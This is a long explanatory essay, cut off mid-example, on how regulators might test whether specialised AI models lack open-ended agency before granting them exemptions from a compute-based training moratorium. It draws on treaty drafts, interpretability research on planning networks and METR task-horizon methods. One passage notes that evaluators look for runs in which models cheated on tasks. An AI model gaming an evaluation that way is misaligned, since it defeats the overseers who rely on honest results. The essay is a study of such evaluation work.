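# Agent tests for specialised AI models that seek a narrow exemption from a training moratorium

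## What is a narrow exemption, and what would an agency test have to show?

A training moratorium is a ban or cap on training AI models above a set amount of computation. In training, a program adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model scores well on its training task. Engineers usually measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of additions and multiplications it takes. People who draft moratoria worry about capability, but they tend to limit computation because inspectors can count it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would rather limit what a trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training.

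A plain cap on training computation treats a model that reads X-rays the same as one that can do any office job if training them takes the same number of FLOP. Drafters therefore tend to add a narrow exemption, which permits developers to train or run an otherwise forbidden model because it serves a limited purpose. The likely applicants are developers of domain models, which are trained or adapted for one field, such as protein structure, weather, driving or theorem proving.

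The case for a narrow exemption is mostly that it would preserve some of the benefits a moratorium would give up. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty gives up some beneficial AI, and they want to keep that loss small. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, thinks the loss would be surprisingly small. In *Engineering the future*, the web version of one of its chapters, he points out that some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are already fairly narrow. In his view, physics already has physicists, and they need better tools.

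Someone then has to decide whether a given model is narrow. They may use an agency test to try to find out whether it has open-ended agency, which is the ability to take on many different goals, including unfamiliar ones, and pursue them over many steps without being told each step. This is a working definition, since researchers define agency in several competing ways.

### The MIRI draft agreement

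Scher and colleagues work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their November 2025 draft is a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China, and it contains three thresholds.

The draft lets anyone train a model without permission below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer's government must report the run in advance, with all the code and data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the training site. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans training. It also caps post-training, which is further training to change or refine what an already trained model does, at 10^23 FLOP.

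Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP) and about two years to reach 10^24, even at full speed. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model near the front of the field in August 2025, took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover it.

The post-training ceiling matters to specialised models because Scher and colleagues count any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. A company that retrains an existing open language model for medicine could therefore use only a tenth of the computation allowed to a company that trains a model from scratch.

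None of these numbers depends on subject matter. The drafters define AI so broadly that they wonder whether the definition wrongly includes spellcheckers and image recognition. A protein model and a chatbot face the same compute limits, which is why the exemption clause, Article IV(4), is needed. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body may authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. A carve-out can either allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

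The decision therefore starts with the technical body and its Director-General. Above them is an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, which appoints the Director-General. Any council member can veto the body's decisions. A variant of the treaty text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, requires a two-thirds vote of the council before an exemption takes effect. If the council does nothing, an exemption fails under this variant but stands under the veto rule.

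The draft comes closest to defining narrowness in Article VIII, which covers research rather than training runs. Paragraph 1 does not restrict research on specific applications that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels", where ASI is artificial superintelligence. Paragraph 2 permits and encourages application-specific work that does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Its examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. A Research Controls division within the technical body would rule on doubtful cases.

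So one clause of the draft names purposes and another names general cognitive capabilities, but the draft sets no agency test for either. Article XIII lets the technical body require evaluations of models from declared training runs, using methods it chooses. The stated purpose of the results is to decide whether the thresholds need revising, so an applicant could not use Article XIII to demand an exemption because its model scored low on a test of agency.

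The omission is a little at odds with the reasons for the treaty. Scher and colleagues worry most about AI systems that stop being passive tools, and they cite models' growing ability to complete long tasks as a sign that models are getting better at pursuing goals. They may expect the technical body to write the test later, as they expect annexes to settle many other details. But purpose alone is a weak filter. A model that only reads scans and a general chatbot retrained to answer doctors' questions are both medical technology, so a regulator who looked only at purpose would have no basis for distinguishing them. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, gives runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes" as its examples of permitted specialised runs, but the word "narrow" does not appear in Article IV(4).

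### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre's proposal, from March 2025, starts from the properties of the system instead. He sorts AI by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the worst dangers come from systems that are strong in all three. His definitions are short enough to give almost whole:

- A system has strong autonomy if it can perform, or "can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks or complex actions of real-world relevance without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, does not.
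- Strong generality means a wide scope of application, success at tasks for which nobody deliberately trained the system, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies here. Self-driving cars do not, and neither does AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein structures.
- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. AlphaFold qualifies; Apple's assistant Siri does not.

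The number of strong properties then determines the risk tier, which sets the requirements. Several tiers require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

| Tier | Systems covered | Requirement for training | Requirement for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case approved by national authorities |
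| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below authorised levels, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan first | Safety case guaranteeing that bound, plus specifications that include controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove and robustness to malicious use |
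| RT-4 | Also above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap | Banned on the same terms |

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation with which Aguirre is affiliated, had set out much the same tiers a month earlier.

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a model on scans and laboratory results, using an estimated 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, the run is illegal unless the technical body grants a carve-out. Under Aguirre's scheme, the run uses one five-hundredth of the permitted maximum and falls below the 10^25 FLOP at which developers would have to report their computation. If the finished model reads scans as well as a radiologist but can neither act alone nor do other work, it belongs in RT-1, and the hospitals need no permission to train it. If it were found to be strongly autonomous,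 it would move to RT-2, which requires registration and audits.

Under Aguirre's scheme, an agency test can shift the requirements for a model that lacks generality by at most one tier. It cannot exempt a model above the 10^27 cap, since Aguirre lists no exceptions to that limit for medicine, driving or anything else. A narrow model can, however, qualify for protection from liability. Aguirre wants developers of systems strong in all three properties to be liable for any harm those systems cause, regardless of fault, but he offers "safe harbors" from this rule to systems that are weak, narrow or passive, among others. A narrow system is one that its developer specifically designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. A passive system is "very limited in its ability even under modest modification" to take actions or perform complex multi-step tasks without direct human involvement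 and control. The developer claims the safe harbour by submitting a safety case, and an agency or an accredited auditor decides whether to grant it.

The passive safe harbour is the closest thing in either proposal to an exemption that an agency test could support, but it is unfinished. Aguirre leaves it to groups of companies, working with NGOs and government agencies, to write the standards that would define its terms, and much depends on how they define words like "easily" and "modest". He gives GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy, yet he notes in the same essay that developers can turn language models into agents by adding software around them. Both judgements can be right only if adding that software counts as more than an easy change, and it is not obvious that it does.

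Aguirre recognises that a narrow and passive system can still be dangerous. He suggests that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. An agency test would not help with that decision.

Existing law already uses autonomy as a criterion, but to add duties rather than lift them. According to European Commission guidance, a model's level of autonomy or tool use can be decisive when officials designate a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk under Annex XIII, point (e), of the EU AI Act. That category covers only models of "significant generality", in the words of *Annex XIII*, so a truly narrow model would fall outside it.

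### Model, scaffold, agent, elicitation

To apply Aguirre's condition about modest modification, we have to distinguish a model from the things people build around it. Four terms cover most of this distinction.

A *model* is the trained network by itself. For example, the small model in a phone keyboard takes in some text, returns a guess at the next word and stops.

A *scaffold*, which many sources call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and a loop to act in. In a shop's chat window, for example, the scaffold looks up a customer's order, adds the delivery record to the text that the model reads, and posts the model's reply. Scaffolds can be very simple, such as Aguirre's example of one that lets a second copy of a model check the first copy's answers.

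An *agent* is a system that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and checking the result. An agent asked to book a train ticket might search the timetable, find that the morning train is full, try the afternoon one and fill in the form.

*Elicitation* is the work a tester does to get a model's best performance, through prompts, scaffolds, tools or further training. A chatbot that gets a long sum wrong will sometimes get it right if the user asks it to write out every step, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Scher and colleagues want their technical body to monitor elicitation because someone may discover a new way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better on a critical test.

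A moratorium regulates the training of models, and an exemption would cover a model, but the score from an agency test reflects the model and the software running it. A model that takes one input and gives one output acts over many steps only when something runs it in a loop, and the tester has to supply that loop. The hospitals in the example would be asking for a ruling on their weights based on a test of those weights inside the tester's software.

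### An exemption comes before the model

A more basic difficulty is timing. An applicant needs the exemption before training starts, because the moratorium forbids training. But an agency test requires a trained model, and the hospitals' model does not exist when they apply.

A regulator can inspect other things on that day. Under the MIRI draft, developers in the monitored band must hand over their code and data before they begin, and may use only techniques from an approved list. A training set made up entirely of scans is some evidence about the resulting model, but it is evidence about inputs, and Scher and colleagues' remark that confident prediction is impossible fully applies to it. A behavioural test has three possible subjects.

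The first is an earlier, smaller model. The MIRI draft lets anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without approval, so the hospitals could build a small version of their model, test it and submit the results with the application. This is the only one of the three available in time. But if the full run uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the small version could use at most one two-hundredth of that computation. Aguirre thinks larger models will almost certainly have new and better capabilities, and that it is hard to say which. This may be less true of a model trained on scans than of one trained on the whole internet, but a regulator could not assume so.

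An agency test could also be run on checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. The MIRI draft gives the technical body the right to request checkpoints and the power to pause a run if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a phrase the draft does not define. This may be the most natural stage for an agency test, because a checkpoint comes from the actual model and a bad result can still stop the run. But someone must already have allowed the run to begin, and a checkpoint is unfinished. If the developer plans post-training at the end, the final model may do things that no checkpoint did.

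Testing the finished model gives the best evidence, since it is the model people will use. But by then the training that the exemption allowed is over and the weights exist. Scher and colleagues insist on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous system. They expect that governments would afterwards have to police the use of models as well as their training, which would be more invasive. A test at this stage cannot undo the training, but the result can still determine whether the hospitals may run the model, may share it, or must lock it away.

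All three are probably best used in stages. A regulator could give provisional permission based on the purpose, the data and a small model, make it conditional on checkpoint tests, and leave permission to deploy until the end. The MIRI draft contains most of the necessary powers but does not combine them into a procedure for exemptions.

### The claim an applicant needs

What would the hospitals want the test to show? Roughly this: *nobody could, with modest effort, turn this model into a system that takes on unfamiliar goals and pursues them over many steps without a person directing each one.*

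This claim must be negative because the exemption depends on the model lacking agency. Most certification requires a demonstration of ability. A learner driver passes by driving, and an aircraft engine passes by running for the required hours. Here the applicant passes when the model fails, so the applicant has no reason to help the tester get the best performance out of it.

A tester can show that a model can work as an open-ended agent by finding one combination of scaffold and elicitation with which it takes on and completes a range of unfamiliar goals. Showing that it cannot is harder, because the model would have to fail with every combination that modest effort could produce, and a tester only ever tries some of them.

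What counts as modest effort is a policy choice that should depend on whom the regulator is worried about. For a product sold to clinics, it might be a few weeks' work by a competent programmer. For a treaty between governments that distrust each other, the situation Scher and colleagues plan for, it might be whatever a rival state's best laboratory could manage with a copy of the weights, and a model that passes the first standard could fail this one.

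Neither Scher and colleagues nor Aguirre reports a trial of an agency test on a model seeking such an exemption, though someone may have run one elsewhere. Neither proposal gives a pass mark, a list of tasks or a rule for how hard the tester must try, so a regulator who wanted to run a trial now would have to borrow agent tests that researchers built for general language models.

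## What counts as open-ended agency?

Before a regulator borrows an agent test, they need to know what it should detect. People use the word "agency" for at least four abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others:

- *Planning ahead* means choosing an action now by working out what could follow from it several steps later.
- *Acting without supervision* means carrying on through many steps with nobody approving each one.
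- *Using tools* means calling on something outside the model, such as a search engine or a calculator, and making use of what comes back.
- *Accepting many kinds of goal* means taking on tasks that differ in what counts as success, including tasks nobody trained the system to do.

These four properties are easy to confuse because language-model agents tend to have all of them. An assistant that organises a conference has to plan, work alone for a while and use a booking site, and it could have been asked to repair a website instead. Aguirre's "autonomy" covers both planning and unsupervised action, while his "generality" is close to accepting many kinds of goal. Specialised systems often have only some of the four.

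| System | Plans ahead | Acts without supervision | Uses tools | Accepts many kinds of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | No: one sequence in, one structure out | No | At most a fixed database lookup | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, for a whole game | Sometimes, such as tables of solved endgames | No: it plays to win at chess |
| Driving system | Yes, both the route and the next few seconds | Yes, where it may run without a driver | Only the maps and sensors its designers built in | No: any destination, but always a drive |
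| Theorem prover with a proof checker | Yes, it searches for a chain of steps | Yes, often for hours | Yes, it sends steps to the checker and reads the errors | Doubtful: any theorem, but always a proof |
| Language-model assistant | To some extent | Only if a scaffold runs it in a loop | Only if a scaffold supplies them | Yes |

The theorem prover has the first three abilities in full, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as booking a train ticket. Suppose a mathematician gives it a statement to prove in the evening. The prover proposes a step, the checker (a program that tests each step against the rules of logic) rejects it, and the prover tries something else. By morning it may have called the checker ten thousand times and found a proof with no human help.

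Unlike the prover, a language model without a scaffold cannot act or use tools, but it will accept almost any goal that a user can put into words. A regulator who tested only for unsupervised action and tool use would therefore reject the prover and exempt the language model, which is the wrong result for an exemption meant for narrow models.

### Planning inside a chess network

Planning deserves a closer look, because researchers have found it inside networks that nobody explicitly built to plan.

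A chess engine such as Leela Chess Zero obviously plans, because its programmers gave it a search procedure that tries out moves and replies. The search relies on a neural network that takes in one position and, in a single pass, assigns a probability to every legal move. That network could in principle work by pattern recognition alone, like a player who attacks two pieces with a knight because such attacks usually work.

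In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network with its search switched off. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it does not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. They tested whether the network already holds information about the rook move while choosing the knight move.

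The network keeps separate internal values, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. They ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied one square's activations into its run on the real board. When they did this for the square where the rook would later land, the network became much less likely to choose the knight move. In one middle layer, the average effect across the puzzles was large enough to lower a 50% probability for the correct move to 13%. Copying the activations for other squares had much less effect, except for the altered square itself and the square where the first move lands.

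They then looked for how this information travels through the network, and found that one component often passes information from the landing square of the later move back to the landing square of the immediate one. Setting that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million like it, cut the odds of the correct move by a factor of more than four in over a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that extracts information from a network's activations. It predicted the move the player would make after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

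That is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues chose unusually tricky positions and tested for only one line of play, without asking whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network and reported look-ahead of up to seven moves, with some evidence that it considers alternative lines. How far the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

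A network can also look ahead correctly and then play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer of Leela's network favours and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer has the solution but the final output does not. They repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working normally, but the late layers were overriding it with a preference for safe play. When they pushed the activations against that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

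A regulator cannot assume that a model with internal planning mechanisms has its actions determined by its plans, or that a model that gives a wrong answer failed to work out the right one.

### Planning inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small grid. The player cannot pull, so one push against a wall can make the level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a Sokoban-playing network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It learns by trial and error, without a simulator of the game in which to try out moves.

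*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that a model-free agent plans. The agent must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions.

The researchers trained probes on the activations for each square to look for plans. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows over the whole grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the network began with an obvious route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one that worked, which is the main evidence that it evaluates its plans. When they made the agent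 stand still for five steps, the decoded plan kept improving.

They then changed the agent's plan in 200 levels that each had a short and a long route, adding values to its activations to mark the short route as "never" and point the agent towards the long one. When they did this at the network's last layer, the agent took the long route and still solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% when they used values from untrained probes. When they tried to change a box's route instead, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

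Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans on much harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they changed what the probe read, a box's movement changed to match in about half of cases, or 82.5% if any of the three other directions counted as a success. They did not find the network evaluating several complete plans and choosing the best, so they concluded with low confidence that it does not search in that sense. Bush and colleagues thought its method looked like a search that simultaneously works outward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

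*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study, settles part of this by tracing the plan to 59 groups of activations, each tied mainly to movement in particular directions. Erasing what these groups had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 groups. The weights connecting the 59 groups extend a path square by square from both ends, and when the path hits an obstacle, they erase its last few steps so that another can form. This is recognisably a planning procedure, whether or not one calls it search. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled a network trained on 10 × 10 grids to solve a 40 × 40 level.

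So a network can learn to plan from ordinary training, and a small change to its weights can make its plans much longer. But the DRC network has just 1.29 million parameters and can only push boxes, and nobody drafting a moratorium wants to stop it. If planning alone disqualified a model, a regulator would have to refuse an exemption to this network and to Leela's.

Evidence that a model plans is better used to ask what its plans can be about. The Sokoban network plans pushes on a grid, and Leela's network plans chess moves. Failing to find planning would also be weak evidence that a model doesn't plan, since Bush and colleagues had to guess in advance which concepts the Sokoban network might plan with. That guess is fairly easy for a box-pushing game but would be much harder for a model trained on hospital records.

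### Three formal accounts of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This is one of the most developed formal definitions.

The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice to look for cheese. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse goes right. The cheese is then moved so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse discovers this over repeated trials. If the mouse switches to going left, it was going right because of the cheese. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because widening the pipe would not change the rock.

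Whether something counts as an agent depends on where the system begins and ends. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models that learn by trial and error. The training process is an agent, but the finished model generally is not, because its weights no longer change.

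This complicates an exemption, because the applicant usually wants to release a finished model. The frozen protein predictor and the frozen chess network clearly fail the test, but the language-model assistant is harder to place. If it is told that the "delete" button now saves files, it will press "delete" to save. One could say that its weights are applying the same fixed rule to a new input, as a thermostat does when the room gets colder. But people also learn of changes by being told, and Kenton and colleagues count people as agents. They also do not require an agent to have more than one goal, since the mouse passes the test even though it only wants cheese.

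MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a score in place of a yes or no. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from the idea that a system is pursuing a goal to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. For a known goal, it is:

MEG = max over *m* of the average of Σ [ log *m*(action | situation) − log(1 / number of options) ]

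Here *m* is a model of how something pursuing the goal would behave. Each level of success has one such model, which is as random as that level allows. The formula picks the model that best predicts what the system did and subtracts the accuracy of a blind guess from that model's accuracy. The sum runs over all the system's decisions.

A mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A blind guess gives each direction a probability of one half, which has a natural log of −0.69. The best goal-based model gives the mouse's actions an average log-probability of −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A system scores zero for any goal that its actions cannot affect.

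The result depends heavily on the goal under test. A protein predictor scores zero for influencing a protein's shape, which its output cannot affect, but it could score highly for predicting that shape accurately. A language-model assistant would probably do badly on any single fixed goal, since it does different things for different users. It does well if the goal is to carry out whatever the instruction asks, which is why MacDermott and colleagues point out that the instruction has to be part of the measured goal. They also warn that scoring a language model on its own text would be uninformative, because any system that behaves predictably looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs.

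MEG measures how strongly behaviour points at a given goal, so a chess engine might outscore an assistant. An exemption, however, depends on how many different goals a system could take up. A low score proves little, because the tester may have left out the goal the system was pursuing. The calculation also requires running alternative behaviours in the system's environment. MacDermott and colleagues tried it on a grid of 40 squares and expect it may become impractical for much larger problems.

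A third position is that agency is relative. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system has agency depends on a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices by the observer. These include where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and which variables to include in the causal description. The choice of variables matters because one reasonable set may show an agent as the source of an action where another shows none.

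The table below applies all three accounts to the five systems. The verdicts follow from the definitions, and none is a measurement.

| System | Adapts if its actions have different effects (causal test, weights frozen)? | Goal on which MEG would be high | Where the observer could draw the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | No | An accurate prediction | The model, or the model plus a laboratory that acts on its predictions |
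| Chess engine | The network does not; the engine might if someone put new rules into its search | Winning | The network, or the network plus its search |
| Driving system | Unclear: it brakes early on ice, but perhaps by a fixed rule | Arriving safely | The software, or the software plus the car and remote staff |
| Theorem prover with a proof checker | Unclear: it tries new steps when the checker rejects old ones | A proof that the checker accepts | The network, or the network plus the checker |
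| Language-model assistant | Unclear: it adapts when a user describes the change | Doing what the instruction asks | The weights, or the weights plus a scaffold |

None of the accounts singles out the assistant as the only system that is not narrow. This is not a flaw, because they were meant to identify agents and goals of any kind, however limited.

The choice of frame matters most for an exemption, because the applicant gets to propose the system's boundary. A developer could describe the prover as only a network that suggests the next line, and an opponent could describe it as a system that works through the night. Both descriptions are accurate within their own boundaries. A regulator can make the question answerable by fixing the boundary in the rules, just as speed limits work because everyone measures speed against the road. The boundary should probably include the weights plus whatever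 someone could add with modest effort, since the danger would come from that combination.

### Why a world model is not enough

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. By a *world model* they mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state. This result seems to offer a way to find general agents by looking inside them.

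The proof assumes a simple environment. It has a finite number of states, the agent sees the current state in full, every state is reachable from every other, and the odds never change. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as "reach the store room, then reach the engineer", or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of reaching each of these goals is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Anyone who can watch how such an agent responds to different goals can then work out each true probability *P* to within

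√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent pairs of goals that it cannot pursue together and record which it chooses. If a gambler reliably picks the better of two bets, an observer can work out the odds from those choices, and can do so quite precisely given enough well-chosen bets. Suppose an action succeeds half the time and the agent's failure rate is 10%. The error in the recovered probability is at most about 0.24 with goals of up to 11 sub-goals, and at most about 0.07 with 101 sub-goals. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

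The result does not cover agents whose goals concern only the immediate effect of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave perfectly without any world model. In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, their agent failed completely at some goals of every length, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but they still recovered an accurate model from it on average. They left open what happens when an agent observes only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes the same claim for that case.

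The converse of the theorem is false, so a regulator can't conclude that a system is a general agent from finding a world model inside it. The DRC network is one counterexample. Taufeeque and colleagues found part of a world model in the weights that extend its paths, but that model covers boxes on a grid, and the network uses it for one goal. A weather model is another counterexample. It may predict the atmosphere very well, but it takes no actions and has nowhere for a user to enter a goal.

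Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a world model exists but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. They add that an agent could learn a good model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly. Turning a model into an agent requires a goal and some way of choosing actions that lead to it. A developer may be able to add both from outside, for instance with a search procedure, so a world model is still a reason to investigate further.

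*World model* has become a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply it to video generators and learned simulators, so a regulator would learn very little from the phrase "contains a world model" in an application.

The theorem implies that a system without a good model of an environment cannot be reliable at long goals there. For example, a hospital's scan reader that has learned nothing about purchasing cannot run the purchasing department. This could support an exemption if inspectors could show that the knowledge was missing, but that is hard to do, and a scaffold might supply the knowledge later.

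### The working definition and its weak point

For an exemption, the useful definition of open-ended agency is still the practical one, the ability to pursue many different goals over many steps. This includes acting without supervision and accepting many kinds of goal. Planning matters as far as the goals require it, whether it happens in the weights or in a program around them. Tools widen what a system can do, but they aren't required. By this definition, the first four systems in the table are narrow, though the prover is a close call, and the assistant counts as an open-ended agent once someone gives it a suitable scaffold.

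The weak point is the word "many", because the number of *kinds* of goal matters more than the number of goals. In the 20-state environment of Richens and colleagues, there are 3.2 million different sequences of five states to visit, but an agent that could complete them all would still have learned only one tiny environment. A driving system will likewise accept millions of destinations. Neither their theorem nor MEG contains a rule for sorting goals into kinds. The number *n* in the theorem measures the length of a goal, not how many kinds there are.

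If a regulator sorts goals by field, with proving theorems as one kind and driving as another, it could underestimate what a theorem prover can do. Many practical problems can be restated as theorems. For example, "There is a delivery round that visits these thirty shops in under six hours" is a mathematical claim, and one way to prove it is to produce the round. A strong enough prover might therefore do scheduling, circuit design and some programming, all within the field of theorem proving.

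Counting only goals that differ from the training data has a similar problem. Someone has to decide how different a goal must be, and the developer knows the training data far better than the regulator does.

Perhaps the most workable approach is to choose a list of very different jobs in advance, such as ordering supplies, repairing a program and planning a delivery round, and count how many the system can finish. The result would still depend on who wrote the list and how they worded it. For example, a theorem prover might pass the delivery task if the tester wrote it as a theorem, but would fail if it were written as an email from the depot.

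## What does a task horizon measure, and what would a domain model score?

The best-known set of test tasks for AI agents belongs to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do on their own. METR summarises a model's results as a *task horizon*, the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A regulator could easily write a limit into the rules, say four hours, and exempt any model that scored below it.

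METR measures task length because, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge that single steps require. The time a human needs for a task is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the number of actions a language-model agent must string together. A domain model, however, can need few actions for a task that takes a human a long time, or many actions for one that a human finishes quickly.

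### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single-step tasks that take a human between one and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One of these, finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. METR later enlarged the suite, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses results on 228 tasks.

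To measure a task horizon, researchers first time people doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, from professionals with an average of about five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so if one engineer takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as one hour long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

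METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its figures, describes the current routine for testing a model. Testers try the model on a small practice set and choose a scaffold. They then give the agent six independent runs at each task (Kwa and colleagues used eight), with a cap on time and on the amount of text it may process. Each run counts as a pass or a failure. If a task has a sliding score, the pass mark is roughly what a skilled human achieved. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated and re-score them.

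The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here *t* is the length of a task, *p* is the predicted chance that the model completes it, and *b* controls how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is exactly 50%, because the two logarithms cancel when *t* equals *h*. A program searches for the values of *h* and *b* that best match the recorded results.

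Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and *b* is 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the difference between the logarithms is −2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.2, and 1/(1 + e^1.2) is about 0.23. The model should complete a four-hour task about 23% of the time. Other lengths work the same way:

| Length of task for a human | Predicted success (h = 60 minutes, b = 0.6) |
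|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |
| 40 hours | 4% |

The same model would have an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons. The 80% figure is more relevant if a regulator cares about an agent that works reliably. If the concern is an agent that someone could run a hundred times until it succeeds once, even the 50% figure understates what the model can do, since it still has a 4% chance of completing a week's work.

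### Human time and machine time

The horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes a person. METR warns that it is not the length of time a model can act alone. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. An agent could also run for a week without passing any task. A four-hour horizon limit in a moratorium's rules would therefore not restrict how long anyone may leave a model running.

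The unit also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's software fixes to contractors, who took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR times people without much context, so a two-hour task in its suite is one that takes a new hire two hours. This would matter a great deal if applicants could do their own timing. A hospital that timed its most experienced pharmacist on a stock-ordering task might record ten minutes where a newcomer needs two hours, which would shorten its model's horizon.

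A model with a two-hour horizon may always pass some two-hour tasks and always fail others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's example is GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's score therefore depends on which tasks of a given length the testers happened to include.

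### A model that fails every task

Suppose a tester gives this suite to a model that only predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. The model cannot fix a bug or write a script, so it fails all six runs of every task.

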